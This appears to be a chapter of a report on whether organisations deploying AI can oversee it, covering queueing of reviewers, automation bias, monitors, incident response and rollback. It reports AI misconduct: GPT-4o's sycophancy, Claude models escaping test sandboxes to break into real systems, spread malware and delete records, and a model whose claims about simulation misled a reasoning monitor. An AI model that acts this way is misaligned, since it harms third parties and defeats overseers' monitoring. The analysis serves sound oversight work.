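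Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The company could not help so many cars at once, and Koopman thought it should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began having trouble. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's managers told city supervisors at a March hearing that they had waited because they wanted passengers to finish their journeys and because PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo suspended the service at 5:55. Stopping new trips did not clear the junctions, so each minute of delay led to more than a minute of disruption on the streets.

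The backlog may also have caused further delays. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff then have to free the right car first, which is difficult if the system treats each car's request separately. Smith speculates that poor sorting of requests could have created longer delays than the staff shortage alone would explain. The order in which reviewers take requests does not change the average wait in Erlang's model, but it does on a crowded street, where answering one request may free five cars.

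The blackout is good evidence for the idea behind a capacity gate. A test of one car at one dark junction would have found little wrong, and the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The failure occurred because too many cars requested help at once for the number of people answering. Waymo responded mostly by changing the system rather than its staffing. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, so cars there need less help, and an alarm goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. When reviewers are in short supply, the cheapest remedy is often to make the AI system request help less often. A deployer that buys its agent from someone else may be unable to do that, and would then need more staff or fewer users.

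### What Waymo and its competitors disclosed

Outsiders found it hard to learn how many people had been available to help. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a regulatory conference in January, Waymo declined to give even the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets. Three weeks later it released the number of stops, but not how many cars had stalled. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a company statement from February, reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 cars. At the hearing on 2 March, company representatives still declined to give supervisors the ratio of remote operators to vehicles, or to say when Waymo would have enough capacity to respond faster.

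One can infer little about that evening in December from the worldwide average. Waymo trains and certifies its assistants for particular kinds of request, so not all 70 can answer every request. About half work in the Philippines, while the team that deals with collisions and emergency services is entirely in the United States. To work out how long a car would wait at a dark junction, one would need to know how many people on duty could answer that kind of request, how long each answer took and how often the cars sent requests.

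Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven driverless-vehicle companies the last of these questions in February 2026, and all seven refused to answer. The other findings in his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* mostly concern the quality of the help. Waymo was the only company with assistants overseas, and the only one where a substantial share of its assistants had no US driving licence. The average one-way signal delay between car and assistant ranged from about 100 milliseconds to at least 300, and no federal standard defines a safe delay. The companies all said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office doubts this because federal investigators found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from an assistant.

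A signal delay of a quarter of a second hardly matters when a car has already waited several minutes for a staff member to become free. That delay has still received a good deal of attention, while the companies withheld the staffing figures that would reveal the longer wait.

Waymo argues in its reply to the senator that the number of requests is not material, because its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an assistant answers. This holds on an ordinary day, but during the blackout some cars did not resolve their questions and stood waiting. A regulator would therefore learn more from the number of requests that hold up a car, and from how that number changes under stress, than from the total. Waymo plans staffing from detailed records of requests by city and time of day, but it regards the frequency of requests and the ratio of staff to cars as trade secrets.

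Two competitors described better ways to deal with a queue. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors how busy its remote staff are in real time. If they come under strain, it can call in more people, pass work to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. The last option ties the scale of the deployment to the capacity to oversee it. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, tries to make waiting harmless. If nobody answers, the truck is meant to make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). Neither company published figures showing how well its approach works in an emergency.

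The clinic group could copy both. It could have the agent take fewer new conversations whenever more than, say, ten referrals are waiting, and send the remaining patients to the telephone line. It could also have the agent tell every waiting patient which symptoms mean they should call an ambulance at once. A 72-minute wait would still be bad service, but it would be less likely to lead to a death.

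### Why a fixed ratio is a poor measure

A regulator could avoid arguments over trade secrets by setting a minimum number of staff, as China has done. The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) allow fully autonomous taxis to run without anyone on board in designated areas if the city government approves and there is at least one remote safety officer for every three vehicles. A fleet of 3,000 would need 1,000 officers on duty, about 14 times as many as Waymo has assistants. But China's safety officers must be able to take control of a vehicle in a critical situation, whereas Waymo's assistants answer questions and do not watch any car continuously.

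Inspectors can check the ratio of assistants to cars by counting, and an operator cannot easily dispute the result. But the ratio leaves out how often requests arrive and how long each takes to handle, which together determine the workload. Waymo has not published its handling time, but suppose an assistant needs 30 seconds per request. Seventy assistants can then answer 8,400 requests an hour. If each of 3,000 cars asks once an hour, the assistants are busy 36% of the time and replies are almost immediate. If 800 of those cars then drive into a blackout and each asks for help at ten junctions an hour, the total rises to 10,200 requests an hour and the queue keeps growing, even though the ratio is still one assistant to 43 cars.

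A fixed ratio also treats small and large teams alike, although ten nurses respond faster than five at the same utilisation. It gives developers no reward for improving their systems, because a car that requests help half as often still needs the same number of officers. An operator that meets the ratio might even let its software keep sending needless requests, because it has already paid for the staff to answer them.

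A large staff may not help if the fault is in their connection to the vehicles or in a system that all the vehicles share. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped at the same time on the streets of Wuhan, some of them on elevated roads. Fortune (2026) reports that passengers were trapped for up to two hours, and that Beijing suspended new permits for autonomous driving a few weeks later. The police suspected a system failure, according to Caixin Global (2026), and nobody was hurt. It is unclear how many remote officers were on duty or what they could do. If Baidu was meeting the one-to-three ratio, it had more than 30 people for those cars, and they still did not get everyone out quickly.

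After the San Francisco blackout, Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters that operators above a certain fleet size should have to meet extra permit conditions showing that they can handle large-scale failures (carried by Insurance Journal as *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*). Cummings also wants the federal government to make sure that companies have backup remote staff for a catastrophe. SFMTA similarly asked that companies expand their emergency plans as their fleets grow and rehearse them with the city. These proposals fit the queueing model well, because 2,000 cars that all request help at once can close a city's streets, while 50 are a nuisance, even if both fleets have the same number of staff per car.

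California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (April 2026) announces that companies will have to answer emergency services within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's order. The department can also limit a company's fleet size when public safety requires it. A limit on response time is harder to meet without improving oversight than a staffing ratio is, since the company has to hire enough people, improve its software or run fewer cars until it meets the target. But an average over a quiet month would still hide a night like 20 December, when one dispatcher's call lasted 53 minutes, so the regulator has to measure response times when demand is highest or in a drill that imitates those conditions. The 30-second rule also doesn't cover the cars' own requests, where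 the backlog began.

For the clinic group, a comparable requirement might be that 95% of referrals reach a nurse within 10 minutes, even when referrals double for two hours. Five nurses would fail this test, and ten would probably pass. Five nurses who could call in another five at short notice would probably pass too, provided the group had shown that the extra nurses come when called.

### Errors that nobody refers

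The queue contains only messages the agent was unsure about, so a fault that leaves it sure of a wrong answer adds nothing to the queue. If an update cuts the agent off from the medication lists and it keeps answering as if patients took no medicines, the nurses' queue may be shorter than usual.

To find such a fault, someone has to read answers that the agent did not refer. Reading all of them at 4 minutes each would take at least 28 nurses on duty at any hour, which would defeat the purpose of the agent. The group could instead have its five nurses check a random sample of sent answers in their idle time. Their combined idle time equals one nurse's time, enough to check 15 of about 417 messages an hour.

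During the fault, when 1 answer in 500 is seriously wrong, a sample of that size turns up a serious error every 33 hours on average. By then the fault has added about 25 serious errors, and the nurses have seen one. They cannot be sure it indicates a fault, because they would see one about once a fortnight even if the agent were working properly. Two within a few days would be much stronger evidence, but more patients would be harmed while the nurses waited for the second.

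This sampling also stops when it is most likely to be needed. If referrals rise from 60 to 75 an hour, the five nurses have no idle time left to check other messages. A group therefore can't count on the same hours both as spare capacity for a surge and as time for sampling. It would be safer to give the sampling to a nurse who never takes referrals, even though the other four would then need help with the queue.

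### Whether reviewers notice what they are shown

These figures are based on the assumption that a nurse who reads a serious error will recognise it, but experiments suggest that many would not. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly, could easily occur under the clinic group's arrangement.

Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) tested almost exactly this task in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. They asked 20 primary care doctors to answer simulated patient messages using AI-written drafts, four of which contained planted errors. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors. Between 35% and 45% of them sent each faulty draft unedited, and only one doctor dealt with all four. The study was small, and the doctors may have been less careful because they knew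 no real patient was waiting, or more careful because they knew researchers were watching.

Training does not seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of instruction on AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate mistakes into three of the recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the group with sound recommendations, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The trial establishes that bad advice misled doctors who had been taught to expect it, but since both groups had AI advice, it does not establish whether the misled doctors did worse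 than they would have done alone.

If the clinic's nurses also miss two-thirds of the serious errors they read, they catch one in the sample every 100 hours instead of every 33, and the fault adds about 75 serious errors before anyone recognises the first. The clinic would need three times as many nurses sampling messages to catch one every 33 hours. The nurses' task may also be harder than that of the doctors, who saw four errors in one sitting. A nurse who approved one message a minute for an eight-hour shift would see a serious error about once in ten shifts if the agent was working normally, and it is hard to stay alert for something so rare.

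Reviewers may also lose the skill their checking depends on. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without the tool, 795 from the three months before its introduction and 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study did not randomly assign doctors or patients, so a change in workload or in the patients could explain some of the drop. Still, a drop this large within months is a reason to retest reviewers regularly and have them do some of the work without the AI.

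Pressure for speed can weaken checking further. Waymo measures its assistants on correctness and handling time, which is sensible as long as managers look at both. In the queueing formula, cutting the handling time from 4 minutes to 2 adds as much capacity as doubling the number of nurses, and it costs nothing. But the formula doesn't account for what nurses miss when they spend less time on each referral. A deployer that reports only how quickly its staff clear referrals could therefore seem to gain capacity while its oversight gets worse.

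In May 2026, executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules between countries, suggested that keeping someone accountable for the whole system matters more than keeping a "human in the loop" to review its decisions (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). This echoes Manheim and Homewood's warning about staff who merely confirm decisions. Accountability gives managers a reason to check how good their reviewers are, but it does not catch errors by itself.

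The clinic group could measure quite cheaply what share of errors its nurses catch by using control samples, as the laboratories do. It could add messages containing known errors to those the nurses check and count how many they find. A regulator would then have a measured detection rate as well as the number of nurses. The planted errors would have to be as rare and as plausible as real ones, or the nurses would learn to recognise them.

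### What automated monitors add

A program can read all 10,000 messages a day without tiring. Suppose the clinic group adds a second AI model that checks every answer and flags those that look dangerous, catching 90% of serious errors and wrongly flagging 1% of good answers. These rates are invented, and a real monitor's may differ.

On a normal day the monitor flags about 100 good answers and fewer than two bad ones, so more than 98% of its alarms are false. Checking them at 4 minutes each takes nearly seven hours of a nurse's time. During the fault, the number of bad answers flagged rises to 18 a day, so a nurse who judged every alarm correctly would find a real error about every 80 minutes, compared with every 33 hours under random sampling. Even a nurse who missed two-thirds of the real errors would recognise one about every four hours. A clinic with five nurses could not realistically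 hire enough extra staff to achieve the same improvement.

A nurse who has dismissed 50 false alarms in a row may dismiss a real one. Hospitals call this alert fatigue, and it can undo much of the gain from monitoring. The group could set the monitor to flag fewer answers, but it would then miss more of the serious errors. It helps to count confirmed errors each day as well as review each alarm. A rise in confirmed errors from two a day to 18 is unmistakable, while a rise in total flags from 102 to 118 is little more than ordinary daily variation.

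Some useful monitors do not depend on the AI's output. Waymo's new alarm is triggered by a jump in queued requests about dark signals. It would have given the company a chance to act soon after 5 p.m., before the junctions filled. The clinic group could set similar alarms on the number of referrals, on complaints, and on how often the agent fails to retrieve a patient's medication list. The last would detect the fault in the running example within minutes and would take almost none of the nurses' time, but only if somebody had thought of that fault in advance.

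A monitor can also fail together with the agent it checks. If both models draw on the same medication lists, an update that disables the agent also disables the monitor, which then approves wrong answers. McDermid and colleagues warned of this kind of shared failure. A deployer should be able to say which data, suppliers and software its monitor shares with the agent, but few clinics could do so without the developer's help.

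Many monitors for advanced models rely on the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. This reasoning can reveal a mistake or bad intention that the final answer conceals. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that this evidence is becoming less reliable. The newest models solve more hard problems without writing down their reasoning, and they are better able to control what their written reasoning shows when asked to. The institute considers that other methods cannot yet fully replace monitoring of written reasoning.

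A deployer's capacity can therefore shrink even if its staff and monitoring stay the same. The clinic group might keep its five nurses, its sampling and its monitor but receive a new model whose errors the monitor catches half the time instead of nine times in ten. Any approval under a capacity gate that was based on the old detection rate would then be out of date, and the group would have to measure the rate again before relying on the new model.

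## Incident response, rollback and staged rollout

Once someone has noticed a fault, the organisation still has to stop it and deal with the damage. OpenAI had to do both in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, made it sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

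OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff monitored early use and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, which removed much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

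OpenAI took about two days to notice the problem, then applied the first remedy within hours. It could act that fast because it controlled the model and its instructions and had kept the old version. A clinic group that rents its agent from a supplier may control only the instructions, or not even those.

### Detection

People find many of the faults that monitors miss. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of cloud-based generative AI services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A clinic group therefore needs a way for patients, receptionists and neighbouring hospitals to report a bad answer, and someone to read those reports at night.

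An assessor working for a capacity gate could test this with a planted fault. The assessor would add fictional patients to the live system, cut the agent off from their medication lists without telling staff the day, and time how long someone takes to raise the alarm. The assessor could also phone the complaints line, describe a dangerous answer, and time how long the report takes to reach a person who can act on it.

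Detecting an incident can take months, even at a company with expert staff. In 2026, Anthropic ran cybersecurity tests in which Claude models had to break into fictional targets. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, believed that the test machines had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and the models entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest of these incidents to April. Nobody at Anthropic noticed until July. The company started searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It identified three incidents on 24 July and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it was able to reach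 had not noticed the intrusions.

The search also missed a break-in from January. It covered about 141,000 test runs in which Anthropic thought a model could have reached the internet, but models had access in other runs too. Anthropic found those runs and the break-in in August, while collecting records for METR, an outside evaluator. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Staff stopped the tests within a day of seeing the first suspicious records, but by then the break-in had gone unnoticed for about six months.

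Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains the delay. The company monitored some high-risk tests live, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The runs each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to interrupt them. Anthropic has since installed a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. Its monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run would have caught the other incidents it studied closely, but not the one involving Mythos 5. That model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true.

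These tests ran with the usual safeguards switched off, so they are poor evidence of how often a customer's system goes wrong. They are better evidence of the need to review logs, because Anthropic had complete records of every break-in but learned nothing from them until someone read them. An assessor should therefore ask a deployer what share of its logs a person or a program reads, and how soon after they are recorded.

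### Triage and the authority to stop

In triage, staff decide whether a report is genuine and how serious it is. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the AI field has no standard severity scale, so each clinic group has to write its own. An assessor could give the nurse on duty twenty reports from a quiet week, add two that describe the same fault in different words, and see whether the nurse connects them.

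To trace the cause of a wrong answer, staff also have to preserve a record of which version of the model wrote it, what instructions the model had, what data it retrieved and who had recently approved a change. If the log holds only the text of the answer, they cannot tell whether the model was at fault or the medication list was missing. The assessor could pick one answer from last month and ask the group to reconstruct how the agent arrived at it. Detailed logs contain patients' private messages, so the group has to protect them and decide how long to keep them.

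Somebody must then have permission to stop the system. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) looked for such a role in the published safety frameworks of leading AI companies, focusing on companies that let AI agents work on their own code. They analyzed the frameworks as engineers would analyze the early design of a plant. They found a named role with the authority to expand a deployment, but no matching role with the authority to shrink one. The companies may well have such people and not mention them. The omission is still odd, because a manager can usually take a week to decide on an expansion, while the decision to stop may fall to whoever is on duty overnight.

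Stopping an AI system has obvious drawbacks and uncertain benefits, so people put it off. Waymo took nearly an hour to suspend its service during the San Francisco blackout. A night nurse who switches off the clinic's agent leaves about 400 patients an hour without an answer, and may turn out to have been wrong. The group can make the decision easier by setting a threshold in advance. If nurses judged every alarm from the automated monitor correctly, the group would confirm about two errors on a normal day and 18 on a day with the fault. A rule that the nurse switches off the agent after six confirmed errors in a day would stop an agent without the fault about one day in a hundred, and an agent with the fault after about eight hours.

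To test the group, the assessor phones in the middle of the night to report six confirmed errors and times how long it takes until the agent sends its last message. The group fails if the nurse needs to reach a manager who does not answer.

How quickly a deployer must respond to a fault depends on what the agent does. Carlucci and colleagues note that a valid control becomes useless if it comes too late, and they question a monitoring delay of 30 minutes for agents that write code. A coding agent could delete a database in the first minute. The clinic's agent sends about 208 answers in 30 minutes, and during the fault there is a fair chance that none of them is seriously wrong.

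### Containment, restoration and notice

Containment means stopping further harm, which does not always require ending the service. The clinic group could hold every answer for a nurse's approval, or switch the agent off only for patients who take regular medication. OpenAI's change to the system prompt was a measure of this kind, and it gave the company time for the slower rollback. But switching off an agent does not always stop what it has started, because it may have scheduled reminders for next week or handed work to another program. An assessor can check for this by watching the outgoing messages for some hours after the switch-off.

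The next step is to restore a safe way of working and confirm that it is safe. In a timed drill, the group would load the previous version on a copy of its system, run messages with known correct answers through it, and reopen the service only if the results were good. The drill should include the messages that piled up during the interruption, because a backlog can last several times longer than the interruption itself.

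Then the group has to find the people it has harmed. In two days the faulty agent sends 20,000 answers, of which about 40 are seriously wrong, and nobody knows which. Reading all 20,000 at 4 minutes each takes 1,333 hours, or 11 days with five nurses on duty at all times, which is too long for a patient with signs of a stroke. Good logs shorten the search. If the log records each failed attempt to fetch a medication list, and only 1 answer in 20 needed the list, the nurses have 1,000 answers to read and can finish in about 13 hours. Meanwhile the group could send all the affected patients a short warning about symptoms that need urgent care.

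The assessor could pick a version of the agent and a time window, and ask for a list of every patient who received an answer from that version in that window. An hour would be a reasonable limit for producing the list. Calling a few of the people on it would show whether the contact details work.

Legal deadlines do little to help these patients because they mostly concern reports to authorities. Sidhu and colleagues summarise the main ones. The EU's AI Act allows 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A clinic that took the full 15 days could still reach its patients far too late.

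### What a rollback needs

A deployer can return to an earlier version only if that version still exists and works. The usual precaution is to *pin* the version, which means specifying exactly which one the system uses and testing any change before accepting it. The clinic group would have to pin the agent's instructions, tools and data format as well as the model, because the update that cut the agent off from the medication lists might not have changed the model.

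Pinning is less dependable when the model runs on the supplier's computers. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) warns that a hosted model is hard to monitor because its workings are hidden and its version may change without notice. The GPT-4o case is an example, at least for ChatGPT users. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's behaviour in about a year, all under the same name, and did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

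A supplier can also retire an old version. The clinic group can then only fall back on another company's model, which will respond differently to the same instructions and so needs its own tests. Shelby recommends connecting to models through a common interface so that a firm can switch suppliers. This makes the switch technically easy, but the group would still have to pay to keep the second model tested and ready, even in years when it never uses it. A contract that guarantees several months' notice before retirement is cheaper and would probably serve most clinics better.

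The last resort is to work without the AI. Shelby sorts a firm's AI systems into three groups: those the firm could replace with another model, those it could manage without by working in a reduced or manual way, and those it could not carry on without. Shelby does not count a fallback that nobody has staffed or rehearsed. A bank's customer-service assistant belongs in the second group as long as the bank keeps a call centre that can take the load. If the bank later cuts the call centre to save money, it can no longer carry on without the assistant, even though its written plan still lists the call centre as the fallback.

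The clinic group's five nurses could answer about 1,800 messages a day by hand, which is 18% of the total. Answering all of them would take 28 nurses, and the group probably cannot keep that many in reserve. Its realistic fallback is a smaller service that answers urgent messages first and directs everyone else to appointments or the telephone. The group needs to decide beforehand how to identify the urgent 18%, and the nurses need to practise answering by hand regularly.

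A manual service may also have to last much longer than managers expect. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports that hospitals spend an average of more than 24 days on emergency procedures after a successful cyberattack. Nurses who can work double shifts for a weekend can't keep doing so for three weeks. To test the fallback, an assessor could ask the group to run one clinic without the agent for a full working day, and then ask how it would staff the clinic on the twentieth such day.

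A rollback cannot undo some actions. Restoring an agent's previous version does not recover money the faulty version has paid out or retract a message a patient has already read. In one of the Claude incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers download code. PyPI's security system removed the package after only about an hour, but 15 computers had already downloaded and run it, and the model used passwords from one of them to enter a security company's systems. In another incident, Opus 4.7 deleted a real company's records.

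The deployer can restore deleted records from a backup, but loses anything staff entered after the backup was made. For most other actions it can only compensate, by phoning the patient or asking the bank to return the money. It is better to build in a delay. If an answer tells a patient to wait or to stop a medicine, the clinic group could hold it for 10 minutes while a monitor checks it. The group could also deny the agent permission to delete anything. These limits make the group less reliant on rollback, so an assessor should count them in its favour.

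Even when an old version exists and nothing irreversible has happened, rollback can fail. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested upgrades to the skills of a simulated robot arm, with rollback as the last of several safeguards. When a new version began to drift from its intended behaviour after activation, rollback succeeded in 79.8% of cases. That figure does not apply directly to a clinic. But if a purpose-built system failed about one time in five, a clinic group that has never rehearsed a rollback has little basis for expecting it to work.

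### Tolerances for wrong answers

A deployer has to decide how much failure it can accept before it can know when to start an incident response or a rollback. British financial regulators already require firms to make this decision about interruptions to their services. A bank must list its important services, set an *impact tolerance* for each, which is the greatest disruption it could accept, and show that it would stay within that tolerance in severe but plausible conditions.

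Firms usually express a tolerance as a length of time without service. Shelby argues that this misses the typical failure of an AI system, which keeps answering on time while its answers get worse. For example, a lender starts serving a new kind of customer, and its credit model scores them promptly but increasingly badly. The service never goes down, so the lender records no breach. Shelby therefore wants tolerances to include a level of error at which the firm treats the system as failed and moves to its fallback. Shelby supports this with invented examples rather than data, and does not say where any firm should set the level. The basic point still seems right, and the clinic's fault illustrates it well, since the agent would answer 10,000 messages a day throughout.

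The clinic group's tolerance for time without service conflicts with its tolerance for wrong answers. If the group allows at most four hours without service, the nurse has a reason to keep a faulty agent running, but if it allows very few wrong answers, the nurse has a reason to switch off a healthy one. A working fallback reduces this conflict because the nurse can stop the agent without stopping the service.

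Engineers who run online services turn tolerances into an *error budget*, the amount of failure they will accept over a period such as a month. They may release changes until they use up the budget, after which they work on reliability instead. The clinic's agent makes about 60 serious errors in a normal 30-day month, so the group might set a budget of 75. The fault adds 18 a day and would use up the spare 15 in 20 hours.

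An error budget lets people settle an argument in advance that they would otherwise have under pressure, with the manager who wants the new feature present and no patients there. But the group can count only the errors it finds. If its nurses catch a third of them, 75 real errors appear as 25, and the group seems to have most of its budget left. It therefore has to measure its detection rate first and adjust the budget to match. The word "budget" may also mislead staff into treating serious errors as an allowance to use up, when each one still needs an investigation.

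### Releasing an update in stages

A deployer can also limit how many people a bad update reaches. In a staged rollout, the new version first goes to a small group of users, which engineers call a *canary*. If no problems appear for a set time, it goes to progressively larger groups until everyone has it. When a problem appears early, most people are still using the earlier version.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update without a staged rollout. The update was for Falcon, which protects companies' computers from attack and runs so deep inside Windows that an error in it can crash the whole machine. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company sent out the update, a small file describing new attack techniques, at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. In those 78 minutes it went to Windows computers around the world,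 and Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million of them.

The error occurred because the file required the software to check a 21st piece of data when the program supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the tests and the earlier files had accepted any value in the 21st position, so the program had never had to read it. The tool that checked new files was designed as if the program supplied 21 values, and it passed the file.

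CrowdStrike released its main program in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But that choice did not cover the small files, which the company sent out fast to keep up with attackers. This was a reasonable aim, since slow updates leave customers exposed to new attacks, and any rule that requires long stages for every change will do the same. Pinning only part of a system is also a weak protection, since a hospital could control which version of the program it ran and still receive the faulty file.

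Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that had already crashed, so somebody had to go to each one and fix it by hand. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, scanned the internet connections of 2,232 American hospitals and found disruptions at 759 of them. The affected services included patient records, medical imaging and fetal monitors. Most hospital services recovered within 6 hours, but about 8% took more than 48. The effect on patients is uncertain because the internet scans could not show whether staff had found ways to keep working.

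A canary release would almost certainly have prevented this. Crashed computers are impossible to overlook, so a few hundred of them would have alerted CrowdStrike within minutes that it needed to stop. The company now releases these files to progressively larger groups of computers, pausing after each one to collect data, and lets customers choose when and where to install them.

OpenAI first gave its GPT-4o update to a small number of users, but this did not prevent the wider release of a sycophantic model. The company compared these users' reactions with those of other users, a method known as an A/B test. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it, as one would expect of flattery, so the fault improved the test results. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the update because the numbers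 looked good. It later called this the wrong decision.

Drawing on workshops with Swedish companies and public agencies, *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026) recommends setting the threshold for each next stage, and the measurements needed to judge it, before the work begins. This would have helped OpenAI only if someone had anticipated sycophancy. For unanticipated faults, the impressions of experienced testers may be the best warning available, and OpenAI now says it will block a release based on them.

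A deployer can test the new version before any patient sees its answers by running a *shadow deployment*, in which the new version answers real messages but the system sends only the old version's answers. Staff then read the cases in which the two disagree. In Qin and colleagues' robot simulation, shadow deployment revealed 40% of the regressions that isolated tests had missed. Across six rounds of upgrades, the full set of checks kept every unsafe version from being activated, while without checks the unsafe share reached 60% by the final round. The checks also lowered the robot's task success rate from 72.9% to 67.4%. Shadow deployment suits the clinic's agent fairly well, but it cannot show how patients would have reacted to the new answers or what they would have written next.

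### How many clean messages are enough

Suppose the clinic group uses a new version to answer 1% of its messages, or 100 a day, and has nurses read every answer. After some days, they have found no serious errors. The group can conclude that the version is safe only if the nurses have read enough answers.

If the true error rate is *p* and errors occur independently, the chance of seeing none in *n* messages is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The group wants to rule out any rate so high that a clean run would be unlikely, say below 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for a small *p* gives approximately:

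*p* = 3/*n*

After *n* cases without an error, one can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. To exclude the fault's rate of 1 in 500, the group needs 3 × 500 = 1,500 messages without an error, which takes 15 days at 1% of its traffic. A nurse spends nearly seven hours a day reading them.

This assumes the nurses recognise every serious error. If they catch only half, a true rate of 1 in 500 looks like 1 in 1,000, and the group needs twice as many messages.

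| Share of serious errors that reviewers catch | Clean messages needed to exclude 1 in 500 | Days at 1% of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,500 | 15 |
| 90% | 1,670 | 17 |
| Half | 3,000 | 30 |
| One-third | 4,500 | 45 |
| None | no number is enough | no end |

The one-third detection rate in the table is roughly the share of planted errors that primary care doctors caught in AI-written drafts. The last row describes OpenAI's A/B test, which could have run for a year without finding the fault, because participants were not looking for flattery and many of them enjoyed it. A 15-day trial that finds no faults therefore shows much less than it seems to if the group running it has not measured its reviewers' detection rate.

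Requiring a clean run would also make the group reject about a quarter of its good updates, because even a healthy agent, with its normal rate of 1 serious error in 5,000 messages, has a 26% chance of making at least one in 1,500. The group could instead allow one error and read about 2,370 messages, which would take 24 days, give the same protection against the fault, and reject only 8% of good updates. Neither trial can confirm that the agent is performing normally. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 5,000 would take 15,000 clean messages, or 150 days, and a healthy agent would rarely produce a run that long.

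The group could save time by starting with 10% of its traffic, which would supply 1,500 messages in a day and a half. If nurses read every answer immediately, this is no more dangerous than a smaller start, because the fault adds the same 2.7 serious errors over 1,500 messages however fast they arrive. It is more dangerous if the group discovers errors late. Suppose the group learns of a wrong answer only a week later, when the patient complains or goes to hospital. During that week the fault adds about 1 serious error at 1% of traffic, 13 at 10% and 126 at full traffic. The first stage should therefore be small when errors take a long time to discover, and each stage has to last longer than that delay.

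The patients in the first stage must also resemble the rest. If the group starts with its youngest patients, few of whom take regular medication, it could collect 1,500 error-free messages and learn almost nothing about a fault in the medication lists. Choosing patients at random avoids this, but it cannot reveal a fault that appears only in flu season or after a drug recall.

The count restarts with every update. OpenAI's five major updates to GPT-4o came about ten weeks apart on average. A clinic group whose supplier kept to that schedule and whose nurses caught a third of serious errors would spend 45 of every 70 days in the first stage of a rollout. During those 45 days, it would also need the supplier to keep the old version running for the other 99% of patients. Reviewers who caught more errors would cut the 45 days to as few as 15, which would give many deployers a stronger reason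 to invest in detection than any drill would.

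## Safety cases written by the deploying organisation

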